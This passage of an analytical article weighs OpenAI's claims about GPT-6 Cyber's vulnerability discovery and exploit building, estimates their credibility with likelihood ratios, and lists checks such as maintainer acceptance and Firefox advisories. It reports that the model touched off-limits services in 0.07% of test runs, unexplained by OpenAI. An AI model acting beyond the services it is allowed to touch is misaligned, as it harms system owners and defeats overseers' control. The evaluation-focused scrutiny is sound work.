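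OpenAI also reports that GPT‑6 Cyber left off-limits services alone in 99.93% of test runs, compared with 94.49% for GPT‑5.6‑Cyber. OpenAI refused to explain what the model did in the other 0.07%, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. This result measures whether the model obeys limits rather than how skilled it is, and OpenAI is its only source.

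Suppose the claim is that, with the same harness and budget, GPT‑6 Cyber can build root exploits for at least three times as many Linux flaws as Sol. The result of OpenAI's comparison might have a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. If we treat it as the better of two results, the likelihood ratio is 2.8. The Firefox flaws might contribute a ratio of 1.3, since they involve different software and no older model for comparison. The modest gain on ExploitGym counts slightly against the claim, with a ratio of 0.7. Multiplying these ratios raises a starting probability of 0.3 to about 0.52. A sceptic who halves the favourable ratios, again without letting any fall below 1, ends at about 0.30, roughly the starting probability.

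AISI's published results don't cover GPT‑6 Cyber. The closest government test is AISI's evaluation of GPT‑6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy in all 11 completed attempts. GPT‑6 Cyber is probably at least as good at such tasks, but extra training can weaken some skills while strengthening others. International Business Times described independent verification of OpenAI's claims as limited.

### What to watch for

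The conventional 90-day window for OpenAI's earliest Linux reports ends in about early February 2027. If maintainers have accepted most of the 304 critical findings by then, with few duplicates, the total of 948 will look credible. If they have rejected a third of the critical findings, or fixed many of them with a few patches, the total will deserve much less weight. Engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits first review findings that go through OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). This should reduce false reports, but Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on the programme, so the maintainers' judgement matters more.

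Google could settle a smaller question by accepting or rejecting the 21 kernelCTF exploits. Readers can also count the credits to OpenAI in the Firefox 160 and 161 advisories and see whether the total approaches 81.

Finding out how much of the result is due to the model would take a fair comparison with an older model whose refusals are switched off, which none of these checks provides. If the older model found most of the 588 new flaws, the result would be due mainly to OpenAI's system and its $1.2 million. If it found fewer than a third of them, even the sceptic should accept that the new model made a large difference.

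Palo Alto Networks and Cisco could also publish their own counts, ideally with severities and the model's name. Both published something about Mythos Preview within weeks of getting it. If they have released no results from GPT‑6 Cyber by the spring, that would be a mildly bad sign, unless their contracts with OpenAI prevent them from publishing.
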